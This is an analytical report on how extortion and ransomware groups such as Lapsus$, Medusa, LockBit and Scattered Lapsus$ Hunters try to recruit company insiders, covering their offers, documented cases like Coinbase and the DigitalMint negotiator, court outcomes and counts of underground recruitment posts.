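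In January 2022, the attackers compromised an Okta contractor's computer to reach Okta's customers. The Board describes the contractor as a victim who did not knowingly help. Such a breach is easily mistaken for insider recruitment because a recruited insider might have given the attackers much the same access. The access route alone therefore cannot show whether anyone took money.

Microsoft did not say how Lapsus$ had obtained the account used to breach its own network. It said that the group's tactics matched those described in its report, which included bribery as well as theft and deception. Lapsus$ announced the break-in while it was still downloading source code, which helped Microsoft's security team interrupt it.

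The lack of named cases is only weak evidence that bribery was rare. Companies have little reason to publicise a corrupt employee, and the Board could not compel them to provide information. Of the 12 targeted organisations it contacted, six supplied information, four declined and two did not reply. Microsoft's unnamed cases may therefore be anything from a small part to nearly all of the bribery that took place.

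### Arrests and court outcomes

British police first arrested Arion Kurtaj on 24 January 2022. Prosecutors described him as a leading figure in Lapsus$. Police seized his phones and laptops, but the attack on Nvidia followed a month later. In March, police arrested seven people aged between 16 and 21 in connection with a hacking group and released them while the investigation continued. Within days, Lapsus$ announced that it was "back from vacation" and posted a screenshot of newly stolen data.

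Police arrested Kurtaj again on 30 March, and his bail conditions banned him from having a smartphone. When they arrested him for a third time on 22 September, they found him with an iPhone. Prosecutors said he had been attacking Rockstar Games, the maker of *Grand Theft Auto*, moments before officers entered the room. According to Gulf News, prosecutors alleged he had posed as a contractor at the company, which would have meant impersonating an insider rather than recruiting one.

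In October, Brazilian police arrested another suspected member. The FBI last saw the group active in September 2022 and thought the arrests had probably caused its decline. Others have since used the name, including Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, which also advertised for insiders, and whoever claimed the 2026 breach of the AI training-data company Mercor.

In June 2023 a judge found Kurtaj unfit to plead after hearing from three psychiatrists, who agreed that he had autism and ADHD. The jury therefore had to decide whether he had committed the acts, not whether he was guilty of crimes. It found that he had committed all of them, and he received a hospital order with restrictions on his release. In September 2025 the Court of Appeal ruled that the jury should not have heard about his earlier hacking convictions, but it dismissed his appeal because the rest of the evidence was very strong.

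Kurtaj's co-defendant was Thalha Jubair, whom the press could not name at the time because of his age. Jubair pleaded guilty to two charges over the BT hacks and denied the others. No employee of a victim company stood trial with them. The US government has since accused Jubair of further thefts with members of Scattered Spider, a related hacking group. It alleges that he and others stole at least $8 million in cryptocurrency using logins they had phished by text message (Krebs on Security, 2026).

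## How do ransomware groups reach employees, and what do they offer?

Extortion groups have approached employees by mass email, in notices on computers they had already encrypted, in private messages, in public advertisements and through paid intermediaries. Most promised a share of a future ransom, which costs them nothing until a victim pays. Of the extortionists described below, only the Medusa gang, which approached a BBC reporter in 2025, offered to set money aside beforehand.

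Kriuchkov visited the Tesla employee in person, but none of these channels requires a visit. The sender can contact many people cheaply from another country, but usually knows much less about each of them.

### Mass email

On 12 August 2021, the email security company Abnormal Security blocked messages asking its customers' employees to infect their own companies with ransomware. *Nigerian Ransomware* (Hassold, 2021) describes the offer and what happened when Hassold's team at the company replied. The sender promised the employee $1 million in bitcoin, described as 40% of a $2.5 million ransom, for running a program called DemonWare on a company computer or server.

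The researchers posed as a fictitious employee and contacted the sender on Telegram. He replied half an hour later, asked whether the employee could access a Windows server, and then sent links to a file that the researchers confirmed was ransomware. They kept him talking for five days.

The sender soon lowered the ransom he expected to $250,000, and then to $120,000 after the researchers said the company's annual revenue was $50 million. Hassold does not say whether the employee's share stayed at 40%, but if it did, the offer had fallen from $1 million to $48,000.

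The sender said he had found his targets, all senior executives, on LinkedIn. He had first planned to phish them and turned to bribery when that failed. He assured the supposed employee that the ransomware would encrypt any security-camera footage too, so nobody would find out. Hassold concluded that the sender knew little about how investigators reconstruct an attack. The sender also claimed to have written the ransomware, although its code was freely available online.

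The sender of the emails told the researchers that he lived in Nigeria and was building a social network. He sent them his LinkedIn profile, then deleted the messages. ZeroFox's *The Malicious Insider Threat* (2026) attributes the emails to a "DemonWare ransomware collective", but Hassold's evidence points to one man using a free program.

That November, Krebs on Security reported that Nigerian police had arrested a 23-year-old suspect. An investigator examining his devices said the suspect had about $2,000, which he had recently stolen from other fraudsters. He could have paid an employee $1 million only out of a ransom.

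The suspect reportedly told investigators that nobody accepted his offer during almost a week of emailing executives, but that thousands of interested people contacted him after the press named him. An anonymous investigator relayed that figure. Some of the messages may have come from researchers or other fraudsters, and people who enquired would not necessarily have carried out an attack. Still, if the account is roughly right, the publicity attracted far more interest than his emails had.

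### Notices on victims' own computers

The LockBit gang launched LockBit 2.0, a new version of its ransomware, in June 2021. On each computer it encrypted, the program replaced the desktop background with a ransom note in which the gang also sought to recruit insiders.

Krebs on Security (2021) published a LockBit recruitment message that opened with "Would you like to earn millions of dollars?" LockBit wrote that it acquired access to company networks and inside information that could help it steal valuable data. It invited readers to supply logins for remote access or company email, or to run its malware on a work computer.

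LockBit's notice was vague about payment. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes it as a promise to pay insiders "millions of dollars", and GuidePoint Security's *Ransomware rebels* (2021) describes the offer as a million-dollar payment. In the published text, however, LockBit only asks whether the reader would like to earn millions. It gives no percentage or fixed price, and explains only that its own income comes from companies that pay to recover files and prevent leaks.

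GuidePoint Security noted that the choice of audience also looks odd, because LockBit had already broken into the company whose staff would see the notice. One possible explanation, which LockBit did not give, is that the gang wanted access to any company, and the readers would include outside technicians repairing the damage, some of whom would have logins at other clients. The appeal also took almost no extra effort, since the gang was already displaying a ransom note. None of these accounts identifies anyone who accepted.

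Krebs on Security saw the notice as part of a wider change in which gangs were dropping affiliates and buying access directly. That overstates the change at LockBit, because Unit 42 found that its affiliates were still responsible for breaking into victims' networks. BlackMatter is a better example. This new gang advertised on criminal forums that summer for access to corporate networks in the United States, Canada, Australia and Britain. It wanted companies with revenue above $100 million and excluded healthcare and government.

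BlackMatter offered to buy access outright for up to $100,000, or to make money from it on terms negotiated case by case. It would check the access before deciding. The cash price is much less than LockBit's "millions", but the seller would not have to wait for a victim to pay. The cash price is also probably a better guide to what a gang would spend from its own funds.

### Private messages

In July 2025 a stranger contacted Joe Tidy, the BBC's cyber correspondent, on the encrypted messaging app Signal. The stranger, who used the names Syndicate and Syn, offered him 15% of any ransom in return for access to his work computer. Tidy consulted a senior editor and pretended to be interested.

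In *'You'll never need to work again'*, Tidy writes that he told Syn he might be interested and asked how the deal would work. Syn explained that Tidy would hand over his login and security code, and the gang would then hack the BBC and demand a ransom in bitcoin. Syn raised the offer to 25% of the final negotiated sum and said the gang would extract 1% of the BBC's total revenue. Syn estimated that the ransom demand could reach tens of millions and that Tidy would receive millions.

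Later summaries differ from Tidy's account. Computer Weekly's *Ransomware gangs focus on winning hearts and minds* describes the second offer as a quarter of 1% of the BBC's revenue, made after Tidy had rebuffed the first. In Tidy's account, his cut depended on the ransom the gang could negotiate, so the two amounts would match only if the BBC paid the full 1%, and he would have earned no share if it refused to pay. He had also expressed interest before Syn raised the offer, so the increase does not show how the gang responded to a refusal.

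Tidy asked for proof that he was dealing with criminals rather than "kids messing about". Syn said he was a "reach out manager" for Medusa, sent the address of the gang's leak site, and invited Tidy to contact Medusa through its account on another messaging service. Anyone could have copied the address, but a reply from the gang's account would have been harder to fake.

To show that the gang would pay, Syn also proposed depositing 0.5 bitcoin, worth about $55,000, through a criminal forum. He said this was the least Tidy would receive after handing over his login. The talks broke down before Tidy took up the offer. Syn claimed that insiders had helped Medusa attack a British healthcare company and an American emergency services provider. Tidy reports these claims without confirming them, and Syn had the same reason to exaggerate as Kriuchkov.

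The gang wrongly assumed that Tidy was technically minded and had high-level access to the BBC's systems. He was never sure whether Syn knew that he was a journalist who covered cybercrime.

After three days Tidy began to stall, and Syn set a deadline of midnight on Monday. The gang then lost patience and sent login requests to Tidy's phone about once a minute. If he had approved one, even by accident, the gang would have got into his account without paying him. The BBC cut off all his access as a precaution. That evening Syn apologised, said the team had been testing the login page, and insisted the offer still stood. When Tidy did not answer for a few days, Syn deleted the Signal account.

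Medusa used both bribery and a technical trick on the same person within days. If an employee hesitates over such an offer, the gang may try to take the access instead, and by then it has learned something about the employee and how to reach them.

### Public advertisements

Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters has published some of the most detailed terms. In *Meet Rey, the Admin of ‘Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters’*, Krebs (2025) describes the group as an apparent merger of Scattered Spider, Lapsus$ and ShinyHunters, whose members came from many of the same chat channels. Unit 42 dates the group's Telegram advertisement for insiders to 5 October 2025. The group wanted staff in much the same industries as Lapsus$ had in 2022, including telecommunications, gaming, call centres and hosting, and preferred companies in countries such as the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and France.

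CYFIRMA's *Resurgence of Scattered Lapsus$ hunters* (2026) sets out the conditions:

- The company had to have revenue above $500 million.
- The group would not accept companies in Russia, China, North Korea or Belarus, or any in healthcare.
- It wanted employees who could provide a remote connection to the company's network, for example through a VPN or Citrix.
- It offered a 25% commission for access to a computer joined to Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a company's accounts and machines. For access to services such as Okta or the administration of cloud accounts, it offered 10%.

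CYFIRMA, a threat intelligence company, does not date the advertisement, but Unit 42 describes the October post as covering the same subjects, so the two are probably the same text or close versions of it. It is less clear that employees would have received those percentages, because the group quoted them for initial access, which brokers also sell, and advertised for employees separately. Krebs reports that a later appeal, in November, offered insiders a share of any ransom the victim paid. The range of 10% to 25% is therefore only a reasonable guess at an employee's cut.

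The revenue threshold was five times BlackMatter's 2021 threshold. That fits Coveware's argument that gangs resort to bribing employees of large, well-defended companies, although two groups are too few to establish a trend.

The group had announced a break until 2026, but ZeroFox's *Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters Announce Return* (2025) found it recruiting again in a new Telegram channel in November, with the same revenue threshold and exclusions. Its posts that month listed more industries, including insurance, finance, car companies and hotels, according to Unit 42.

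They also tried to calm readers' fears. The security company CrowdStrike had just confirmed that it had dismissed an employee who had shared screenshots of internal systems with the group. ShinyHunters told reporters it had agreed to pay the employee $25,000. Unit 42 does not say whether the employee had answered an advertisement, so even this case doesn't show that the advertisements worked.

The group offered different terms to outsiders. In February 2026 Dataminr, which monitors public sources for emerging threats, found it recruiting women to make deceptive phone calls for $500 to $1,000 each. It promised to provide a script and pay upfront, whereas an employee would have to wait for a share of a ransom that might never be paid. The group may have been willing to lose $1,000 on a bad caller, but a large advance to an unknown employee would be a bigger risk, as Kriuchkov had recognised.

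Arrests disrupted the group in autumn 2026. *ShinyHunters Defiant After FBI Calls on Members to Come Forward* (Arghire, 2026) reports the arrest of a suspected ShinyHunters leader. ThreatRoundup's *Cyble Sorts the Real ShinyHunters From the Copycats* (2026) adds that Rey, the public face of Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, was in custody in Jordan by late September. Other people then began using the names. The security firm Cyble judged that an impostor ran a Telegram channel called "Scattered Lapsus Hunters". If so, an employee who answered a post there would not have been dealing with the original group.

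### Brokers and referral fees

A gang can also pay an intermediary to find the employee, which was Kriuchkov's role in the Tesla plot. Research from 2026 suggests that intermediaries are now common in the wider market for corrupt employees.

Intel 471's study, which Pogorelec summarises, found that criminals offered fees to brokers who could supply a suitable employee and to people who could refer one. Some recruiters built relationships over time, and others looked for people willing to apply for a job at the target company and misuse their access once hired. Criminals offered to pay for each action, for a single sale of access or data, or for a continuing arrangement, and some offered a share of the revenue. The money could go to the employee, the go-between or both.

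TrendAI likewise found brokers, recruiters and referral bonuses. In ITPro's account of the study, the most specific offer was $1,000 a day for a FedEx employee who could upload tracking information. The fraud market differs here from the ransomware cases, because the employee would earn a fixed wage for a narrow task whether or not anyone paid a ransom. ITPro does not report whether anyone took the job.

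Good examples from extortion are harder to find. Intel 471 recorded criminals looking for insiders to support intrusion and extortion, but these requests don't show that a broker supplied any. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are recruiting the people who hold cloud logins* mentions one criminal who claimed in October 2025 to have recruited an insider, but it gives no evidence beyond the claim itself.

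Some brokers recruit the employee first and look for customers afterwards. According to ZeroFox, they advertise the information they obtain to other criminals. An extortion group that buys from such a broker avoids much of the risk of recruiting, because it doesn't have to reveal its plans to the employee. But it has to trust the broker, who may exaggerate the access or sell it twice. The employee may not know that the final customer is an extortion group, and may think they are agreeing to a minor sale of data.

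ZeroFox also believes that recruiters search social media and criminal forums for people who complain about their employer or need money. This is plausible, but ZeroFox's example is an open recruitment post on a forum, not a message to an unhappy employee. In the documented cases above, the senders chose people for their job or seniority, or addressed anyone reading.

### How the offers compare

| Approach | Who received it | Payment offered | Evidence that the sender could pay | How it became public |
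|---|---|---|---|---|
| DemonWare emails, 2021 | Senior executives found on LinkedIn | $1 million, as 40% of a hoped-for ransom | None | Abnormal Security blocked the emails, and its researchers replied |
| LockBit 2.0 notice, 2021 | Anyone who saw an encrypted computer | "Millions of dollars", with no stated rate | None, apart from the attack on the reader's screen | The notice appeared on victims' computers |
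| Medusa's messages to Tidy, 2025 | One reporter with no special access | 15%, then 25%, of the ransom | A proposed deposit of about $55,000 | Tidy played along and published his account |
| Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters' advertisements, 2025 | Telegram readers, with conditions on their employer | A share of the ransom, with 10% or 25% quoted for initial access | None in the published terms | The group posted them openly |
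| Broker and referral offers, 2026 | Employees and people who could find them | Fixed payments, referral fees or profit shares | Escrow in some cases | Researchers monitored forums and messaging channels |

Both senders who targeted specific individuals chose badly. A LinkedIn profile shows a person's job title, but not which systems they can reach or whether they would betray their employer. The DemonWare sender wrote to executives when he needed someone with access to a server. Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters avoided this problem by specifying what kind of company it wanted and letting employees come forward, but it gave up secrecy by doing so.

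A share of the ransom sounds generous because the sender chooses the ransom figure used to calculate it. The employee cannot control whether the company pays or how far the gang lowers its demand, and may not be able to check how much the gang finally received. Matt Hull of NCC Group told Computer Weekly that well-resourced groups such as Medusa and Qilin can afford to attract insiders, while smaller gangs often lack the means. That is true of deposits and fixed payments, but a man with $2,000 could promise twice what Kriuchkov first offered at Tesla, so the size of an advertised reward is little evidence of whether the sender can pay it.

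A gang's record of attacks also gives an employee little assurance of being paid. Medusa's leak site listed dozens of victims, which is evidence that its affiliates can break into companies but not that they pay their helpers. Only money held by a third party would protect the employee if the gang broke its word, and Medusa's proposed deposit of about $55,000 was a small part of the millions that Syn said Tidy would earn.

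The best-documented approaches all failed. The DemonWare conversation is on record because researchers impersonated an employee, and the Medusa conversation because the target was a reporter. The Tesla recordings were made because the employee went to his manager. The public notices and advertisements show the terms but not who replied. According to Help Net Security, Intel 471 found that much recruitment moves to private channels, so the cases that researchers see probably understate the total. Those cases may also make recruiters look clumsier than they are, because successful approaches are the least likely to become public.

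## When have insiders actually helped extortion groups?

Insiders helped extortionists in at least three public cases. Support agents copied customer records for the criminals who extorted Coinbase, a ransom negotiator sold his clients' secrets to BlackCat, and a CrowdStrike employee shared screenshots that reached Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters. In a fourth case, a ransomware group recruited an employee through a forum, but it is unclear what the employee then did. None of the four is a documented case of an employee letting a gang into the network for an attack, which is what most recruitment advertisements describe. The best evidence for that crime is still Microsoft's finding about Lapsus$, but Microsoft named no victims.

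### Coinbase's support agents

On 11 May 2025 Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, received an email from someone who claimed to have customer data and internal documents and wanted money not to publish them. In a filing to the US securities regulator, which the website Thrunt reproduces, the company wrote that the unknown sender appeared to have paid several contractors or employees in support roles outside the United States. These workers had collected the information from systems they already had access to for their work.

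The sender demanded $20 million. Coinbase refused to pay and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the arrest and conviction of those responsible (*Protecting Our Customers*, 2025).

*Former Coinbase Support Agent Arrested in India Over Insider Data Breach* (Apostol, 2025) reports that the breach affected about 69,500 customers. The agents took names, addresses, email addresses and identity documents. They did not get passwords or the private keys that control cryptocurrency, so the criminals could not empty accounts directly. Coinbase said the criminals wanted the data so that they could pose as its staff and persuade customers to send them money. They could therefore profit from the bribes even if Coinbase refused to pay the ransom. Coinbase promised to reimburse customers who had been tricked.

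Coinbase forecast that the attack would cost it between $180 million and $400 million (*Coinbase warns of up to $400 million hit from cyberattack*, Arab News, 2025). That is 9 to 20 times the ransom demand. The forecast is an early estimate of the company's own costs, not of how much the criminals earned.

Coinbase had noticed part of the theft before the email arrived. The company told affected customers in its *Notice of Data Breach* that its monitoring had detected a small number of people at overseas support locations improperly accessing customer information. Molly White, who writes a newsletter on the technology industry, took the regulatory filing as an admission that Coinbase had been dealing with the problem for months. The company concluded only after the email that the separate incidents belonged to a single campaign.

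The most specific account of the bribery comes from a lawsuit by Coinbase customers against TaskUs, a Texas-based outsourcing company that handled customer support for Coinbase from India. Fortune (2025) reported that their amended complaint, filed in September 2025, alleges that the breach was linked to an employee at a TaskUs centre in Indore who began stealing data in September 2024, eight months before the ransom demand. When customers first sued in May 2025, TaskUs told Fortune (2025) that the claims had no merit.

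The size of the bribes is uncertain. Digital Money Box's *Coinbase Data Hack Suspect Named, Filing Alleges TaskUs Employees Earned $500K* puts the alleged total at more than $500,000, while the crypto exchange MEXC reports offers of up to $2,500 per person. Both are second-hand accounts of court papers. If both are right, at least 200 people took money, which seems inconsistent with the small number Coinbase described. Perhaps $2,500 was the payment for one job and some agents did several. According to White, the agents reportedly earned less than $5,000 a year, so a single $2,500 payment would have exceeded six months' wages.

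In December 2025 police in Hyderabad arrested a former Coinbase customer service agent. The company's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, announced the arrest and wrote that there were "more still to come", as The Week (2025) reported. This may not be the person in the complaint, because the agent's name is not public and Hyderabad is far from Indore.

Coinbase's own statements therefore remain the best evidence that agents took bribes. The company had an interest in blaming a few "rogue" workers rather than its own controls. But it had little reason to invent a story that exposed it to lawsuits and an estimated cost of up to $400 million.

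### The CrowdStrike employee

CrowdStrike dismissed the employee in October 2025 for sharing pictures of his computer screen with outsiders. Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters had published the pictures on Telegram by the time CrowdStrike confirmed the dismissal in November. The company said that nobody had compromised its systems and that it had referred the case to law enforcement.

ShinyHunters claimed more than that, telling the news site BleepingComputer that it had agreed to pay the insider $25,000 for access to CrowdStrike's network. It said he had also supplied authentication cookies, which keep a user logged in, but that CrowdStrike had already detected him and cut off his access. The group also said it had tried and failed to buy CrowdStrike's reports on ShinyHunters and Scattered Spider.

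CrowdStrike and the hackers agree about the screenshots. The only evidence for the payment and the cookies is the group's own account, and it isn't clear whether the employee ever received any money. The group's admission that the cookies arrived too late is more believable than a boast would be, since it gained nothing from describing a failure. However, the hackers had also claimed to have breached CrowdStrike through one of its suppliers, and the company said that claim was false.

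The employee's job and how the two sides met are not public. The group's advertisement appeared in October, the month he was dismissed, so he could have answered it, but he could equally have been in contact with the group earlier. Neither side reported any harm to customers.

### A long-serving employee on a hacking forum

*Insider Threat Indicators and Detection* (2022), by the security investigations firm Kroll, describes a December 2021 case in which one of a company's longest-serving employees replied to a hacking forum post offering cash for access to corporate networks. Kroll reports that a ransomware group recruited the employee a few days before the company was due to wind down for the holidays.

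Kroll doesn't identify the company or give the employee's job, the payment, the access provided or the damage. The timing would have suited an attacker because fewer staff would have been watching the network, but Kroll doesn't report an attack.

Even so, the case is evidence that a public advertisement can reach a willing employee. Such evidence is missing for the LockBit and Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters advertisements. The case also suggests that long service does not guarantee loyalty. However, this employee was already reading a forum where criminals trade, and may have been much easier to recruit than someone who receives an unsolicited offer. The case deserves less weight than a court record because it comes from a company that sells protection against insiders and used the story to introduce its advice.

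### The negotiator who sold his clients' secrets

Angelo Martino's help to BlackCat is the best-documented case, because he pleaded guilty and prosecutors published some of his messages. He worked for DigitalMint, a Chicago incident-response firm. Starting in April 2023, he gave BlackCat the insurance policy limits and negotiating positions of five DigitalMint clients. Neither the clients nor his employer knew, according to the Justice Department's *Florida Man Working as a Ransomware Negotiator Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy*.

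CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months* reports that Martino privately told a BlackCat affiliate to keep rejecting offers from one client, a hospitality company, until he found out the most it would pay. In a chat that the client could read, he offered $1 million and called it "a very serious offer". The affiliate refused as instructed and replied that the gang knew about the company's insurance. The company eventually paid almost $16.5 million.

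All five clients paid, for a total of $75.3 million, including nearly $26.8 million from a nonprofit organisation and nearly $25.7 million from a financial services company. It is unclear how much Martino's information added to the total, since some of the clients would probably have paid a large ransom anyway.

BlackCat gave Martino part of the ransoms in return. His exact share is not public, but authorities seized about $10 million in assets from him, including two houses, cryptocurrency, a food truck and a fishing boat. Most of that probably came from betraying clients, because the separate attacks he carried out with two colleagues produced only one ransom, of about $1.3 million. The seizures are at best a rough guide to his share, since cryptocurrency he received in 2023 may have changed greatly in value.

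It isn't clear whether BlackCat recruited Martino or he approached the gang. CyberScoop reports, from court records, that he was already involved in crime when DigitalMint hired him in 2022. If so, he may have been closer to an insider who volunteers than to an honest employee whom a gang gradually corrupts. DigitalMint said it had done background checks. In July 2026 a judge sentenced Martino to 70 months in prison.

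### Insiders who became affiliates

Martino carried out his own attacks as a BlackCat affiliate with Kevin Martin, another DigitalMint negotiator, and Ryan Goldberg, who managed incident response at the security firm Sygnia. BlackCat's developers recruited and vetted affiliates, then gave each one a password-protected website for running attacks, according to the indictment in *United States of America vs. Ryan Clifford Goldberg and Kevin Tyler Martin* (2025), filed in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida.

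The three men attacked five companies in 2023.

| Victim | Month | Ransom demanded | Ransom paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device company in Florida | May | About $10 million | $1.27 million |
| Pharmaceutical company in Maryland | May | Amount not stated | None |
| Doctor's office in California | July | About $5 million | None |
| Engineering company in California | October | About $1 million | None |
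| Drone manufacturer in Virginia | November | About $300,000 | None |

After BlackCat's administrators took their 20%, each man received about $340,000 from the single payment. The attackers also caused a leak of patient data from the doctor's office, according to the US Department of Justice.

Goldberg told the FBI that an unnamed co-conspirator had recruited him to "try and ransom some companies", and that he took part to get out of debt. Breached.company's *The Shocking Case That's Rocking the Cybersecurity Industry* reports this, citing an FBI affidavit. The co-conspirator was evidently Martino, whose employer and home town match the affidavit's description. The article is unreliable on some details, such as the date Goldberg entered custody, but the admission is consistent with his later guilty plea. Goldberg and Martin pleaded guilty in December 2025 and each received a four-year sentence.

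In the attacks on these five companies, the three men acted as affiliates, not recruited insiders, although people often call them insiders. A recruited insider sells something the employer has entrusted to them, such as a login or a set of records, while an affiliate chooses the victims and contributes skill and labour. There is no sign that Goldberg or Martin worked for any of the five companies, and DigitalMint said that the men had not used its systems or its clients' data. The terms also differ, as BlackCat's affiliates kept 80% of a ransom, while the Medusa gang offered Joe Tidy at most 25%.

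In the same year, Martino betrayed five clients and attacked five companies with his colleagues. All five clients paid, but only one of the companies did. His inside information may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups of victims weren't comparable. The clients had already hired a negotiator, which suggests that they were willing to consider paying, and some of them could raise sums that a doctor's office could not.

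### Suspicions about negotiators and ShinyHunters

On 8 October 2026 the FBI arrested Edward Dubrovsky, an executive at CyberSteward, a Canadian firm that negotiates with extortionists. *FBI Arrests Executive at Ransomware Negotiation Firm* (Krebs, 2026) reports that prosecutors charged him with conspiring to extort money by threatening the confidentiality of information, and with interfering with commerce by threats. The complaint is sealed, so the detailed allegations are not public. Unlike Martino, he has not pleaded guilty, and no court has tested the charges.

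Most of what is known about the suspicions comes from anonymous sources. In September Dutch police had arrested Pepijn van der Stap, a suspected senior member of ShinyHunters, while he was logged in to Signal. According to a source cited in *Feds Suspect Ransom Negotiator Ran ShinyHunters Extortion Site* (Krebs, 2026), van der Stap's messages showed frequent conversations with Dubrovsky and with at least one executive at a large American consulting firm. The source said these executives often knew about new victims before the victims themselves did. Dubrovsky allegedly also knew that ShinyHunters had stolen data from the FBI and did not warn the bureau.

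According to two sources, FBI investigators believe that at least one executive at the American firm helped operate Shinywire, a website used to press nearly 100 hacked organisations to negotiate. Krebs did not name the firm or anyone there, because prosecutors had not charged them.

Negotiators often talk to criminals as part of their job, and a hacker might mention a new victim just to show off. Helping to run an extortion website would be very different. Even if investigators prove everything, these executives would resemble Martino more than the Coinbase agents, because they would have abused a position between victims and criminals. No public allegation suggests that they gave ShinyHunters access to an employer's network, and the group usually gets in through phishing and stolen logins.

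### Contractors, support staff and engineers

The four cases where someone helped, or agreed to, have less in common than the word "insider" implies.

| Case | Insider's position | What the insider supplied | Payment | Strongest source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase | Overseas support contractors or employees | Customer records | Bribes, of disputed size | The company |
| CrowdStrike | Employee, job unknown | Screenshots, and allegedly login cookies | $25,000 agreed, according to the criminals | The company, for the screenshots only |
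| Kroll's client or contact | Long-serving employee, job unknown | Unknown | Cash offered, amount unknown | An investigator |
| DigitalMint | Negotiator working for the victims | Insurance limits and negotiating positions | Part of each ransom | A guilty plea |

None of the four cases is known to involve a senior engineer, but the insider's job is unknown in two of them. The Coinbase case involved support staff, and the complaint against TaskUs alleges that they worked for an outside supplier. Martino was an outside supplier to the companies he betrayed. Other evidence also points towards ordinary workers. The phone-shop staff who carried out SIM swaps had modest jobs, as did the Tesla employee who reported Kriuchkov. Microsoft found that Lapsus$ had recruited people at suppliers.

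Support workers are plausible targets because they can look up many customers' records as part of their job and, like phone-shop staff, are often poorly paid. They may also feel less loyalty to a client than to their direct employer. Fortune's anonymous source said the hackers behind the Coinbase breach had also targeted other outsourcing firms, sometimes successfully.

But support workers may be easier to catch. An agent who opens thousands of customer records leaves a pattern that monitoring can detect, while an engineer who hands over a login once can later claim it was stolen. Support workers also far outnumber senior engineers, so they would probably appear more often even if criminals approached everyone at the same rate. Four cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

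In all three cases where we know what the insider supplied, it included information that was valuable in itself. The Coinbase agents did not have to run malware, and Martino could raise a client's ransom without opening its network. Gangs usually advertise a share of a future ransom, but the agents' pay did not depend on Coinbase giving in. This may have made the offer easier to accept, although Martino did take a share and apparently made a lot of money from it.

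### Successful cases that stay hidden

The most successful insiders are probably missing from this list. Coinbase had already detected improper access by individual agents, but it disclosed the scheme publicly only after the extortion email arrived. If the criminals had quietly used the data to defraud customers, the public might never have learned that the agents were working for the same people.

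Company secrecy probably hides other cases too. Kroll's is public only in anonymous form, and Fortune's source did not name the other outsourcing firms.

Martino's clients had little chance of discovering what he had done. The talks would have looked to them like an ordinary negotiation with a stubborn gang, and they ended with their data back or a promise of silence. DigitalMint said it learned of the investigation from the Justice Department in April 2025, about two years after he began selling information. The last of the five clients had paid its ransom more than 18 months before the company learned of the investigation.

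## How common is insider recruitment?

Nobody knows how often extortion groups try to recruit employees. For 2025, one security company counted 91,321 underground posts about insiders and another counted 41. In a survey from the winter of 2021–22, 65% of security executives at large companies said that criminals had approached them or their staff. These figures measure different things, and none of them counts employees who agreed to help. Breach investigations come closest to counting them, and in the one set that allows an estimate, investigators attributed at most about 3% of cases to bribed employees.

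Reports of rapid growth are also doubtful. The longest series of counts suggests that the number of public advertisements seeking insiders or posted by them peaked in 2022 and has since fallen by roughly half.

### Flashpoint's count of underground posts

The threat intelligence company Flashpoint has published that series, which counts posts on criminal forums and chat channels that seek insiders, advertise an insider's services or merely discuss the subject. Flashpoint usually also gives the number of unique posts, which is smaller because criminals often repeat the same message in many places.

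| Period | All posts | Unique posts | Unique posts a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2021 | 12,455 | 3,450 | 314 |
| January–November 2022 | 109,146 | 22,985 | 2,090 |
| January–June 2023 | – | More than 7,400 | About 1,230 |
| July–September 2023 | – | 3,277 | About 1,090 |
| January–June 2024 | – | 8,497 | About 1,420 |
| 2025 | 91,321 | Probably 12,783 | 1,162 |
| July 2026 | 12,653 | 1,132 | 1,132 |
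| October 2026 | 9,731 | 927 | 927 |

The figure for early 2024 comes from BetaNews' *Vulnerabilities rise in first half of 2024* (2024), and the figures for July 2026 come from TechRadar's *Are employees to blame for rise in insider access threats?* (2026). Flashpoint published the rest itself.

For 2025, Flashpoint's *Insider Threats* (2026) reports 91,321 posts, 12,783 "notable" posts and an average of 1,162 posts a month, and it mentions data running from 1 January to 24 November. The average almost certainly refers to the notable posts, because 12,783 posts over 11 months come to 1,162 a month, while 91,321 posts over a year would average about 7,600 a month.

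The 12,783 posts are probably unique posts. Flashpoint's 2022 average counted unique posts, and TechRadar reports about 34 unique posts a day between July 2025 and July 2026, or roughly 1,030 a month. Flashpoint describes the 12,783 as notable, meaning that they have a particularly concerning target or level of detail. But it found only 15 notable posts in all of October 2026, so it cannot have used "notable" in the same sense both times.

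On this reading, unique posts fell 44% between 2022 and 2025, from about 2,090 a month to 1,162. The October 2026 count was lower still, although Flashpoint recorded an 8.2% rise from September.

The total number of posts does not show this fall because criminals were repeating themselves more. The total was 9,731 in October 2026, close to the 2022 average of about 9,900 a month, but there were over ten posts for every unique one, compared with about five in 2022. In June 2026 ZeroFox cited the 91,321 posts to show how efficient it is for criminals to recruit an insider, although that number includes repeats and general discussion.

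### Has recruitment grown?

Unique posts about insider recruitment rose almost sevenfold between 2021 and 2022, though the growth rate depends on the starting year. Flashpoint (2022) attributed the growth during 2022 mainly to the expansion of criminal communities on Telegram, which gained 200 million active users between April and November, and thought Lapsus$ might also be partly responsible. The number of channels in which Flashpoint found such posts rose from 703 to 3,964, nearly as fast as the posts themselves. Much of the increase may therefore reflect growth in the number of channels available or in the number Flashpoint monitored.

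Nisos' *The Insider Threat Digital Recruitment Marketplace* (2025) describes a "rapid increase" in insider activity from 2019 to 2024. This is consistent with Flashpoint's series, which was much higher in early 2024 than in 2021. But Nisos gives no counts of posts over time. It cites growth in its own investigations, which also depends on how many clients hire it, and surveys about insider attacks in general.

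The 1,132 unique posts in July 2026 were about half the monthly average for 2022, although TechRadar's article on that month presents insider access as a rising threat. TrendAI instead claims that the market has become more organised, which could be true even if the number of advertisements fell.

Changes in how Flashpoint collects posts do not easily explain the fall. In mid-2023 it acquired technology that it says lets it add many new sources quickly. By 2025 it was finding insider posts in 10,475 channels, more than twice as many as in 2022. A wider search should have raised the count. However, a change in how Flashpoint recognises duplicates could have lowered it, and the published figures are not enough to rule that out.

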